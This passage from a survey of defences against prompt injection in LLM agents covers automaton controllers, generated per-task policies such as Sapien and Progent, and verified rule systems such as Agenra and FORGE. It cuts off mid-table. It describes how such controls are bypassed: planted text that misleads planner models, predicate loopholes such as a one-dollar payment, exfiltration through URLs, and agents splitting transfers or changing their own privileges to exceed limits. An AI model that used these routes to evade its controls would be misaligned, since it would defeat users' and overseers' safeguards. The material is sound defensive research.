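Praetor's guarantees assume clean recordings. Dang advises operators to make them in an isolated test environment with prepared prompts, and to make about ten times as many as the 500 used in the main tests, because the smaller set misses rare but legitimate sequences. Operators would have to anticipate those sequences when preparing the prompts. Live traffic contains them but may also contain attacks. Forrest and colleagues faced a similar choice between artificial messages and real mail, and suggested that a combination would probably work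 best.

### Changing tasks

A learned automaton goes out of date when the agent's work changes. After Dang replaced 20% of an agent's tools but kept the old automaton, 24.0% of legitimate runs failed. Updating the automaton with 350 sequences approved by people reduced this to 3.8%. Dang estimates the labour at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence.

Human approval is meant to stop an attacker from gradually widening the profile. But a reviewer has 90 seconds to tell a new routine from an attack designed to look like one. Dang suggests that a second language model could group and summarise the refused calls for the reviewer. Those calls may contain attacker-influenced text, so the summaries could mislead the reviewer.

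For open-ended agents, Dang recommends more recordings, a carefully chosen pruning threshold and a second firewall such as Aegis. These measures can help, but a general-purpose assistant has few routines for an automaton to learn. Its users keep asking for new combinations of steps, and the controller must either refuse them or permit so many actions that an attacker also has more options.

### Learning where an argument came from

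Other systems learn from past behaviour without building an automaton from sequences of calls. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), a language model compares earlier benign and hostile conversations and writes rules about which information an agent may share, generalise or withhold. Another component converts incoming messages into a fixed, structured format before the agent reads them, which leaves an attacker less room for persuasive wording.

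Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, address a gap in Praetor's guards. Praetor compares each argument with past values of that argument, so it can't learn that an email should go to whoever filed the current ticket. Agent-Sentry tracks whether an argument came from the user's request, a trusted tool or untrusted content such as an email. It checks each call that has an outside effect in up to three stages:

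1. A classifier considers the origin of the arguments and the calls made so far. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on as ambiguous.
2. For an ambiguous call, code checks arguments such as recipients and account numbers against values from earlier benign runs, and also checks whether they came from a trusted source.
3. If doubt remains, a language model compares the call with the user's request and decides.

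On recordings from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two test suites for prompt injection, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that had succeeded against the undefended agent and allowed 95.1% of the benign runs. Praetor's figures cover all attempts, including those the model would have ignored, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Because Agent-Sentry was tested on fixed recordings, no attacker could adapt to the defence.

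Unlike Praetor, Agent-Sentry learns from labelled attacks as well as normal work. This helps with attacks like those in the training data but gives less assurance about new ones. In one version, hand-defined tests replace the trained classifier, and the first stage allows any call that matches none of the learned rules instead of refusing it by default.

Origin is also an imperfect guide, because legitimate tasks often depend on untrusted content. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from that file. When the account is new, the classifier and the list of known values can't settle the case, so the language model checks for signs of manipulation, such as a command in the middle of the bill. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks real but carries the attacker's account number.

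## Can a safe automaton be generated afresh for each task?

A general assistant has few routines for a controller to learn, and the same tool call can be right for one request and wrong for the next. An agent asked for a refund has to call `send_money`, but the same call is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A policy fixed in advance must either permit transfers during the summary or forbid the refund. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that whether an action violates security depends on whose instruction led to it and what objective it serves.

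A fixed policy has the same problem when it is moved to unfamiliar tasks. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model writes rules and refines them on sample tasks and attacks. Under these rules, no attack succeeded on tasks from another domain, but only because the rules had become severely restrictive.

The alternative is to write a new policy for every request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the rules for a task and the system checks the agent's actions against them. Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones, so it can't enforce rules that need an automaton, such as requiring the agent to read the transaction history before it pays anyone.

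### A regular expression for one request

The blog post *Mitigating prompt injection with model-defined finite automata over agent trajectories* (dystopiabreaker.xyz, February 2026) describes the simplest version. A planner model reads the trusted task description and writes a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of permitted sequences of calls. A compiler turns the expression into a state machine, which checks a separate agent model's calls.

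In the post's example, the agent has to look up who took part in an introductory meeting on May 15th and schedule a follow-up for 10am on May 19th. The planner writes:

`(search_calendar_events | get_day_calendar_events)+ create_calendar_event`

The vertical bar means "or", and the plus sign means "one or more times". The agent must therefore look something up in the calendar at least once, and may then create one event. If an instruction planted in the May 15th entry leads the agent to try to email the participant list to a stranger, the machine rejects the call because `send_email` isn't in the expression, and sends the agent a reminder.

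The expression contains only tool names, so it has the same weakness as the customer-service table. A hijacked agent can still create the one event it is allowed, invite the attacker and paste private notes into the description. The date and time could be fixed from the request, but the right participants are unknown until the agent has read the calendar.

### Changing the rules during the task

A planner can also forbid something the task needs. Suppose the calendar lists the participants by name and their addresses are in a contacts list. The expression doesn't allow `search_contacts`, so the agent can't finish the task. dystopiabreaker.xyz lets the agent report the problem to the planner, which may amend the expression after analysing the agent's transcript.

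If the transcript includes the results of tool calls, this step reopens the channel that the design had closed. An attacker could write in the calendar entry that the participants' addresses are now on a certain web page. The agent tries to fetch the page, the state machine blocks the request, and the agent appeals. The planner then reads the same entry, which makes the appeal look reasonable. The attacker has to mislead two models instead of one, but the same text may mislead both. If the planner grants the appeal, the state machine enforces the attacker's change as strictly as any other rule.

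The planner would be less exposed if it read only the original request and the refused call, but the call's arguments can still contain the attacker's words, for instance inside a web address.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with amendments by separating those that add permissions from those that remove them. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and code blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. An update from $P$ to $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

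$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this condition. Any update that fails the check counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. Permissions therefore can't grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

In the running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the next update adds three tools, which requires approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, an update restricts Slack messages to that recipient and takes effect automatically. One of the recent messages contains planted text asking the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and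 proposes to allow `send_email`, the solver detects that this would expand the policy, and the approver can deny the change.

This protects the user only if the approver says no. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept everything, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, but that drop can't be attributed to the solver, since no expansion was ever denied. Without any updates, the first policy brought the rate down to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%, and only 6% of the updates needed approval.

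*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that adversarial tool results may cause Progent's update mechanism to relax its constraints. The objection holds when approval is automatic, because the solver detects the relaxation but lets it through.

Narrowing a policy can still help an attacker. Suppose the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and an attacker controls the text from which the model learns the user's Slack name. The update may then allow messages only to the attacker's account. The solver accepts this change because the old policy already allowed messages to that account, even though the new policy blocks messages to the intended recipient.

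### Sapien's policy language

Sapien, the system of Tiffany and colleagues, mostly avoids amendments by writing the dependence on later data into the policy at the start. Instead of waiting for the transaction history and then naming the recipient, the policy requires from the outset that the recipient be someone in the history. Its language extends regular expressions:

- `a . b` means `a` and then `b`.
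- `a + b` means either `a` or `b`.
- `a*` means any number of calls to `a`, including none, and `a+` means at least one.
- `a || b` means both, with their steps interleaved in any order. It suits a request made up of independent subtasks.
- `a@x` stores the arguments and result of the call as the variable `x`. Under repetition, `x` becomes a list of all such calls.
- `a(k=PREDICATE(p))` permits the call only if the function `p` accepts the value of argument `k`. A policy can also give a fixed value for `k`, and it leaves any argument it doesn't mention unconstrained.
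- `defer(g)` marks a part of the policy that a language model will write during the task.

The language model writes the functions in ordinary Python, along with the expression. Sapien compiles the policy into a nondeterministic automaton, in which the same event may lead to several next states. For each path that fits the calls so far, it keeps a configuration $(q, \rho)$, where $q$ is the state and $\rho$ holds the variables stored along that path. Sapien allows a call if at least one active configuration permits it.

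### The refund, call by call

The request is "refund the person who sent me money last week". A policy for it could look like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
  send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me),
             amount=PREDICATE(was_received))

def last_week():
    return [t for t in history.result
            if t.incoming and days_ago(t.date) <= 7]

def paid_me(name):
    return any(t.sender == name for t in last_week())

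def was_received(amount):
    return any(t.amount == amount for t in last_week())
```

Suppose the only payment in the past week was \$40 from Ann, and an attacker who controls the agent wants it to pay Eve, a stranger. In the table, $c_1$ is the record of the call to `list_transactions`.

| Proposed call | Decision | Active configuration afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | (Start, nothing stored) |
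| `send_money("Eve", 40)` | Refuse | (Start, nothing stored) |
| `list_transactions()` | Allow | (History read, `history` = $c_1$) |
| `send_money("Eve", 40)` | Refuse | (History read, `history` = $c_1$) |
| `send_money("Ann", 40)` | Allow | (Refund sent, `history` = $c_1$) |
| `send_money("Ann", 40)` | Refuse | (Refund sent, `history` = $c_1$) |

The first transfer to Eve fails because the agent hasn't read the history. The second fails because `paid_me` doesn't find Eve in the history. The repeated refund to Ann fails because the policy contains `send_money` only once, so the agent can't drain the account by repeating a correct payment.

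Eve can get past this policy by sending the user one dollar. She is then among last week's payers, and \$40 is still among last week's amounts, so the policy permits a \$40 transfer to her. Each predicate in Sapien's language receives the value of a single argument, so `was_received` can't check whether the amount came from the proposed recipient. One repair is to have `paid_me` also require that exactly one person paid the user last week, as "the person" implies. Eve's dollar would then block Ann's refund, but the \$40 would not go to Eve.

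*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a related gap. If a policy restricts where the recipient comes from but not the amount, planted text can raise the amount and the policy still permits the transfer. How much a generated policy protects depends on details like these, and the model has to get them right for every request.

The refund never has more than one active configuration, but several arise when a call fits more than one part of the policy. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from the company Acme to accounting and to reply to a question from Bob. Both subtasks start with an email search, and the policy leaves the search terms open because an agent may word a search in many ways. The controller can't determine which subtask a search belongs to, so it keeps both possibilities. `inv` stands for the search that should find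 the invoice, and `bob` for the one that should find Bob's question.

| Call | Active configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | `inv` = first search; or `bob` = first search |
| Search for "Acme" | `inv` = first, `bob` = second; or `inv` = second, `bob` = first |
| Forward the Acme invoice | `inv` = second, `bob` = first |
| Reply to Bob | `inv` = second, `bob` = first |

The forwarded email is an Acme invoice only if `inv` is the second search, so the controller discards the other configuration. By waiting until this point, it avoids an early guess that might have blocked an honest agent. However, the number of configurations to track can grow quickly. Three subtasks of this form can produce six, and five can produce 120.

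### Tasks that depend on a document

Some requests don't contain their own steps. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", any tool might turn out to be necessary. Sapien's first policy permits a single call and leaves a hole after it:

`get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)`

Once the agent has fetched the page, it must ask Sapien to fill the hole. The function `gen_todo` puts the page's contents into an instruction, a language model writes a policy for that instruction, and Sapien inserts the result. Suppose the list asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to email Alice a summary of `notes.md`. The new part of the policy permits one forwarded message and one new email, each to a fixed recipient and only after the agent has read the relevant source.

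Code can't check whether the email is a faithful summary, so the policy can call `verify_with_ai`, which asks a language model a yes-or-no question and shows it only the notes and the proposed email. Text planted in the notes may mislead the model. But the model's answer can only make the policy stricter, so an attacker who fools it can corrupt the summary but can't change the recipient or send a second email.

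When a model fills a hole from a web page, it writes rules after reading outside text, as in the amendment step. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated part of the request to that page, as if its text were in the prompt. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore add a task without prompt injection. The important difference from an appeal to the planner is that the first policy, written from the user's words, specifies which source the model may read and when, so an email the agent opens later can't change the rules.

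The argument is weaker for pages with several authors. A user who trusts Bob's list may not have thought about the comments underneath it, but `todo.result` contains the whole page.

### What the policy writer may read

Outside such holes, the model that writes Sapien's policy reads only the user's request and the tool documentation. Tiffany and colleagues don't assume that this model can resist prompt injection, so they keep hostile text away from it. Data from the run still affects decisions, but only as input to checks that are already fixed. Eve can add a payment to the history, but she can't remove the requirement that the recipient appear there. In the terms of the general guarantee for automata, this keeps the controller's rules intact.

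*ClawGuard* follows the same principle. Its rule writer receives only the system prompt and the user's message, and is instructed to queue doubtful commands for the user to confirm. Sapien instead returns a refusal to the agent, with an explanation to help it choose another step. This spares the user from having to confirm commands but might also help an attacker.

The trusted inputs can contain hostile instructions. A user may paste a stranger's email into the request, and the policy writer then reads it as the user's own words. If the tool's supplier provides the documentation, a malicious supplier could write instructions into it. Tiffany and colleagues exclude this second case by assuming that tools behave as documented.

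A language model can also make mistakes when its input is clean. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined policies that a language model wrote in a single attempt in Rego, a language for access rules. Of the policies meant to deny something, 62.5% had incorrect rules. Of those that should have made access depend on ownership, 60% lacked that condition. In a typical error, the policy applied to any nurse instead of only the assigned nurse.

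These figures don't apply to Sapien, which has the model criticise and correct its first draft and works with short requests instead of an institution's rules. The same type of error can still occur, and it is hard to notice because a policy that omits a condition works normally until an attacker exploits the omission.

### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

In their worst-case analysis, Tiffany and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls the agent and check whether an attack can still succeed under the policy. They trust a language model only when it writes the first policy or fills a hole from untainted data. They also assume that every `verify_with_ai` check passes and that a hole filled from tainted data permits everything.

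They decide each case as follows:

1. If the policy completely forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If the policy admits the benchmark's own example of the attack, the attack succeeds. Only AgentDojo supplies such examples.
3. If neither settles the case, Gemini 3.8 Flash receives the policy and the goal and searches for a permitted sequence. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
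4. Tiffany and colleagues judge the remaining cases by hand.

AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and the analysis uses 949 pairings of these tasks with attack goals. The other benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 longer tasks in realistic software with more than 600 tools. It has no attack goals, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212, each aimed at tools and data that the task uses. One goal is to change a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation while the agent compiles interview feedback.

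For comparison, the same models wrote a plain list of allowed tools for each task. The table gives the percentage of attacks the policy ruled out. The Toolathlon columns cover a random subset of 20 tasks with 40 attacks, and the last column shows how many of those tasks were completed under Sapien and how many without any policy.

| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, tool list | Toolathlon, Sapien | Tasks completed |
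|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4 | 93.4 | 30.0 | 67.5 | 1 fewer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 94.8 | 22.5 | 85.0 | 2 fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 30.0 | 62.5 | 1 more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 93.2 | 35.0 | 77.5 | Same |

On all 212 Toolathlon attacks, which they ran only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the tool list ruled out 32.4% and Sapien 64.6%.

The tool list does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks there need a tool that has nothing to do with the user's task. Sapien still more than halves the share of attacks that get through. On Toolathlon, the attacks use the task's own tools, so a list of tool names can block few of them, and most of the protection comes from the rules about order and arguments. Toolathlon is therefore the better test of what the automaton adds. The ranking of the models on Toolathlon means little, because with 40 attacks, each one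 changes a model's score by 2.5 percentage points.

The analysis pessimistically assumes that every judge fails. It is less strict in other respects, because a search that finds no exploit doesn't prove that none exists, and Sapien's own designers made the manual decisions. It also covers only the listed goals, so a policy that rules out all of them may still permit some other harm.

These rates aren't comparable with Progent's 1.0%. Without a defence, the agent in Progent's test carried out 39.9% of the attacks, whereas in the worst-case analysis every attack on an undefended agent counts as successful.

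### Attacks that remain

Most of the remaining attacks (82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon) depend on meaning. Usually the harm lies in content that the agent writes during a permitted call, such as the false recommendation in the interview summary, where the tool and file are right but the text is wrong. Sapien either leaves the text unconstrained or has a language model check it, and the analysis assumes that the check fails.

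Some of these attacks involve no tool call. One AgentDojo goal is to make the agent output a certain sentence in its answer, and this goal accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) proposes to enforce a task's policy while the model generates its output, which could in principle cover answers as well as calls, although somebody would still have to define which sentences are harmful.

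The same category includes tasks that delegate to untrusted data. If the user writes "follow the instructions in this notice" and an attacker wrote the notice, Sapien fills the hole from the attacker's text. Better rules wouldn't help, because the user has asked the agent to obey the attacker.

Loose policies, where Sapien's language could have expressed a tighter rule, account for 16% of the remaining attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, the policy often fixed the folder or code repository that the agent could write to but not the exact file, so an attacker could change other files there. In one AgentDojo case, the policy fixed which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient. In another, the model misspelled an argument's name, and the real argument went unchecked because Sapien ignores arguments that a policy doesn't mention. Comparing each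 policy with the tools' definitions would catch the misspelling.

The other 16.1% on AgentDojo come from read-only tools. The policies often leave these tools unrestricted so that agents can explore, but one of the attack goals is to make the agent visit a certain web address, and the address itself can carry data to an outsider.

### The price for honest users

On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks under Sapien than without a policy, depending on the model. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Many failures occurred because the policy writer couldn't see the data, a restriction that protects it from hostile text but also hides facts it needs. In one task, the request mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel" but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so an exact comparison blocked the booking.

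How well an agent recovers from a refusal depends on the task. On Toolathlon, agents overcame 84% of the refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, the controller refused 54 calls in 388 runs, and only 17 of those refusals were followed by an allowed call. Most of the refusals there blocked the action the task depended on, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to perform it.

A stateful policy can also preserve more utility than a simple list of allowed tools. In an AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The model that chose the allowed tools left out `send_email` because of the risk of data theft, and the task failed because the to-do list called for a reply. Sapien deferred the decision until the agent had read the to-do list, then allowed the agent to email only the person who had sent it.

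The larger drawback is the added time. On AgentDojo, tasks took between 66 and 144 seconds on average with Sapien and between 12 and 62 without a policy, and most of the extra time went into writing the policy. On Toolathlon, the average with Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 548 to 679 seconds. On tasks that agents completed both with and without Sapien, they needed about 20% fewer steps with it, probably because the policy also serves as a plan.

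### Requests that a policy can't repair

Sapien treats the user's request as correct, so if the user asks for a fraudulent email or names the wrong file to delete, the policy permits it. Tiffany and colleagues leave such cases to content moderation or a separate confirmation step. A vague request produces a broad policy. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost any action on email. If there are two Bobs, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, though one may be an attacker who chose the name.

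Like other controllers that only refuse calls, Sapien can't make a stalled agent finish. It also doesn't control when the agent makes a permitted call, or the order of calls when more than one order is permitted. A hijacked agent could therefore use the order of two harmless messages to reveal whether Mark is ill, just as it could with a room booking.

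## What do hand-written and formally verified policies add?

People can also write a policy in advance instead of having a model generate one for each request. Before an agent uses the policy, they can review its rules, test them and sometimes prove that the rules have certain properties. This takes work, and the rules have to suit every task the agent will do under them.

### Offering only the permitted tools

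The simplest hand-written policy is a list of tools for each state, and the harness shows the model only the tools on the current list. In a customer-service task, for example, the model first sees only `read_ticket`, then only `write_summary`, and then only `send_email`. If planted text in the ticket tells the model to send an email at once, the email tool is not yet on its list.

A model can still call a hidden tool if it has seen the tool's name, perhaps in the planted text itself, and the harness executes every name it recognises. The harness therefore has to check each call against the list of tools shown to the model, which makes the design equivalent to a transition table. Showing the model a short list still helps uncompromised agents, because they waste fewer steps on calls that the controller would refuse.

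In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured a coarser version, in which a language model picks the allowed tools once per task from the user's request. On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 25.2% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 79.0% to 72.4%. Lists that change with the state could stop more attacks because they also restrict the order of calls, but they still don't check the calls' arguments.

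### Agenra's policy language

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a language for policies that also cover arguments, the origin of data and the number of calls. In their main example, an agent has to extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address in a directory and email her the result once. The attacker can plant text in documents, messages and tool results, and so may control which calls the agent makes, their arguments and their order. Shivakumar and colleagues assume that the tools do only what the policy declares and that the directory is correct.

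The policy for this task combines several kinds of rule:

- **Labels.** Every stored result has a sensitivity level, and a result derived from several others gets the highest of their levels. The tool `Sanitize`, which selects the public fields, is the only one that may lower it. Only public data may go into an email.
- **Origins.** The body of the email must be a result of `Sanitize`.
- **Slots.** The recipient must match a slot that only a particular directory lookup can fill. If a later lookup returns a different address, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task.
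- **Quotas.** The user and the application each have a list of permissions, and both lists must allow a call. Here each allows one email.
- **Approvals.** The application can also require a reviewer to approve the exact email. An approval works once.

To apply these rules, the controller records every call it has allowed, the label and sources of each result, the contents of the slots and the use of each permission. A finite automaton cannot store this record, because the record grows with every call.

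The agent names a stored result instead of pasting text into the email. The controller retrieves the contents, so it can trace them to the tool that produced them without interpreting the text. Identical text from another tool doesn't qualify. The drawback is that the agent can't write the email in its own words.

Agenra deducts from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't refund failed calls, because a call that reports an error may still have had an effect. An honest agent that is allowed only one email therefore can't try again if it fails. Agenra also processes one call at a time, so simultaneous calls can't exceed a quota.

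### How a wider permission can break a task

Quotas make policies hard to maintain. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the controller charges each call to the first permission on the list that fits and isn't used up:

| | Permission 1 | Permission 2 | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B, once | A, once | Allowed | Refused |
| Widened | A or B, once | A, once | Refused | Allowed |

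Under the widened policy, deleting A uses up permission 1, which leaves no permission for B. So a change that only added a permission breaks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one.

A better way of choosing which permission to use wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose one permission allows the agent to delete A or B, another allows it to delete A or C, and each can be used only once. The agent first deletes A. If the controller uses up the first permission, the agent can't then delete B, and if it uses up the second, the agent can't delete C. The controller has no information about which permission the agent will need later.

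Agenra therefore checks revisions before anyone installs them. A revision preserves the old workflows if

$$\text{Adm}(P) \subseteq \text{Adm}(P')$$

where $\text{Adm}(P)$ is the set of call sequences, with their results, that policy $P$ admits. These sets can be too large to list, so the proof follows the remaining quotas step by step.

If a revision only raises quotas, the new policy never refuses a call that the old one allowed. Let $r_i$ be what remains of permission $i$ under the old policy and $r'_i$ what remains under the new one, so that $r'_i \ge r_i$ at the start. When the old policy charges a call to permission $j$, the new policy has at least as much of $j$ left, so it can charge the call to $j$ or to an earlier permission $k$. If it charges $j$, $r_j$ and $r'_j$ both fall by one and the inequality still holds. If it charges $k$, the old policy must have skipped $k$ because $r_k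 = 0$, and $r'_k$ can't fall below zero. The inequality therefore holds after every call.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested the checks on 51 revisions of their own, of which 21 preserved every workflow and 30 lost at least one. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30, typically in about a tenth of a second. They also certified a real change that raised the free quota in Dyad, an open-source app builder, from five messages to ten. The simplified model of Dyad left out the real program's refunds for failed messages and its resetting of the quota after a time.

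Preserving workflows doesn't make a revision safe. In the report task, raising the email quota from one to two passes the check because everything that worked before still works, but the agent can now send a second email.

### Three meanings of "verified"

Agenra's core is written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Calling such a system "verified" can refer to any of three claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

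**The enforcer follows the policy.** Many of the Lean proofs concern the same functions that decide on calls at run time. They show, for example, that an allowed email has the required origin and that the controller uses up an approval before the tool runs. This supports the premise, in the general guarantee for automata, that every transition follows the rules. But no proof covers the ordinary Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to the core and runs the tools. A tool's declaration can also be wrong. In one test, a tool deleted more files than its declaration listed, and the controller allowed it.

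**The policy can be checked against a stated property.** Shivakumar and colleagues wrote down what a correct email is in the report task: its body comes from `Sanitize`, it goes to Alice, it has an approval and it is the only email sent. They then searched every sequence of up to eight events in a model of the task and found no violation. When they raised the email quota to two, the search found a violation in which a second email was sent. A Lean proof shows that the search misses nothing within the model, but the result still depends on the model's list of possible tool results. Search time also grows quickly with the number of events. Six events took 0.8 seconds and eight took 154, and at that rate ten would take about eight hours.

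No proof can establish that a policy captures what people want, and Agenra's own example shows how easily a policy can fall short. The original policy for the report task had no rule about the origin of the email's body, so it allowed any public text to go to Alice. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their trials with real agents, this policy allowed five that it should have refused. They added a rule about origin, but the revised policy still lets the agent run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text and send the result. Closing this gap takes another rule about what goes into `Sanitize`. Experts had left two gaps in a policy for a very small task, and the proofs about the enforcer could not reveal either.

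### What Agenra added in trials

The agent trials compared Agenra with no guard and with a simple guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand for the same task. Agenra used its original policy, without the origin rule. Under four fixed attacks, an unguarded agent based on a Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and one based on a Hermes model sent it in 1 of 20. With either guard, neither agent sent it in any run.

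The attacks still often kept the agents from completing the real task. With or without a guard, the Qwen agent completed it in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs and the Hermes agent in 10, although both had completed it in all five runs without an attack. In separate trials on GitHub tasks with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials don't measure Agenra's value.

Agenra didn't stop more attacks here than a carefully written guard, so the case for it is that a program can check changes to the rules. This matters little for a single task that never changes and more for a company that keeps revising its permissions.

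The extra work is hard to judge. For the report task, Agenra needed 79 lines of code and 37 lines of declarations. An equivalent version built on the policy engine of CaMeL, a defence that attaches permissions to data, took 70 lines but had 13 branches to Agenra's three. Nobody has measured how long developers take to write such policies or how often they make mistakes, but Shivakumar and colleagues systematically altered a policy in 67 ways. Agenra rejected only seven versions as malformed. Of the other 60, seven allowed something forbidden and 24 lost a useful workflow; two did both. The running time is negligible, at one to three milliseconds for a workflow of three to five calls.

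### FORGE: rules over the history of events

Palumbo and colleagues take a different route past finite states. Their controller, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, and notes which earlier events may have influenced each new one. People write rules over this record in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. The following rules, adapted from their main example, stop an agent from emailing secrets to an outsider after reading untrusted text:

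```
influenced(E) :- untrusted(E).
influenced(E) :- depends_on(E, F), influenced(F).
secret(E) :- sensitive(E).
secret(E) :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).
deny(A) :- external_send(A), influenced(A), secret(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second line applies to its own output, so the influence of an untrusted document spreads through any number of intermediate steps.

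Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document with planted instructions, then reads an internal file, and then tries to email an outside address. The email depends on both, so the last rule denies it. For a single agent, two yes-or-no variables would be enough to enforce this rule. The full record becomes useful when several agents work together. If one agent has read the internal file and another hasn't, the second is still allowed to email outside addresses unless the first has sent it a message. A rule can also require that an approval belong to the same agent session as the action, however many sessions there are.

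FORGE's threat model lets the attacker control outside content and one of the agents. Its guarantee depends on complete mediation and correct event recognition. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the rules express what the user wants. A language model can translate written instructions into Datalog, but people then have to check that the rules cover every instruction and add nothing else.

Whoever installs FORGE must choose a default for actions that no rule allows or denies. The rules above only list what is forbidden, so they need a default of "allow" and don't protect against unforeseen attacks.

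### What FORGE's rules cost

Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. The first reproduces the information-flow policy of FIDES, which blocks important actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The second checks each action and its arguments to determine whether the user requested the effect and whether the target comes from an acceptable source. In all the runs in this table, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

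| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With a tool list for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| With FORGE, FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| With FORGE, rules about arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The FIDES rules prevent half of the tasks that the rules about arguments permit, and they improve security very little. Compared with the plain tool list, the rules about arguments lower the attack success rate by 2.2 percentage points and the completion rate for harmless tasks by 10.9 points. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

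The attack success rates include some attempts that FORGE blocked, because AgentDojo can count an attack as successful once the agent proposes the harmful calls. Without the blocked attempts, the rate under the rules about arguments is 0.2%, and the remaining successes are in the agent's written answers, which FORGE didn't check in this test. All the attacks followed one standard pattern that wasn't adapted to the rules, so a determined attacker might do better.

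Strict rules can also help an agent complete more tasks when there is no attacker. Palumbo and colleagues tested this by translating the written policies of two simulated companies from tau2-bench into Datalog. Three models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times each. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. The airline's gain came almost entirely from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one action, presumably because the refusal identified the company rule the agent was about to break. The average cost of a run rose by less than 4%.

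In another test, five agents had to assess drug side effects, and each session needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a US government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were correct either way. The average run took 67 seconds with FORGE instead of 59, because agents often tried to query without approval, were refused and then asked for it.

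Palumbo and colleagues also connected FORGE to two existing products. In Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, FORGE stops the agent from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit. In OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can serve several people at once, it limits what one person can learn from another's conversation through shared memory. These are the researchers' own case studies. Organisations that use stateful policies day to day appear to have published little about how often the rules block legitimate work or how much maintenance they need.

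### Running totals and the solver

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the model itself as the attacker and assume that it knows all the rules but can't change or bypass them. Their controller translates each proposed action into a formula and gives it to an SMT solver together with the current state and the rules. If the solver finds a contradiction, the controller blocks the action.

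Their main experiment concerns a daily transfer limit of 500. The state consists of the total transferred so far, the limit and the agent's privilege level, which starts at 1. The total may not exceed the limit, and changing the limit requires a privilege level of at least 10. An agent trying to move 600 might transfer 350 and then 300. Each transfer is below 500, so checking each call separately would allow both. The solver adds 300 to the stored total of 350 and detects that 650 exceeds the limit.

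The test had 90 scripted cases. In 30 the agent had to get past the limit by splitting transfers, in 30 by changing the rules or its own privileges, and the other 30 were harmless payments. Wu and colleagues ran them with six models and compared three guards. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. The table covers the other five and gives the share of the 60 attacks that each guard blocked. (The paper labels this share "accuracy", but its other scores fit this reading.)

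| Agent's model | Checks of single calls | Language model as judge | Solver with stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
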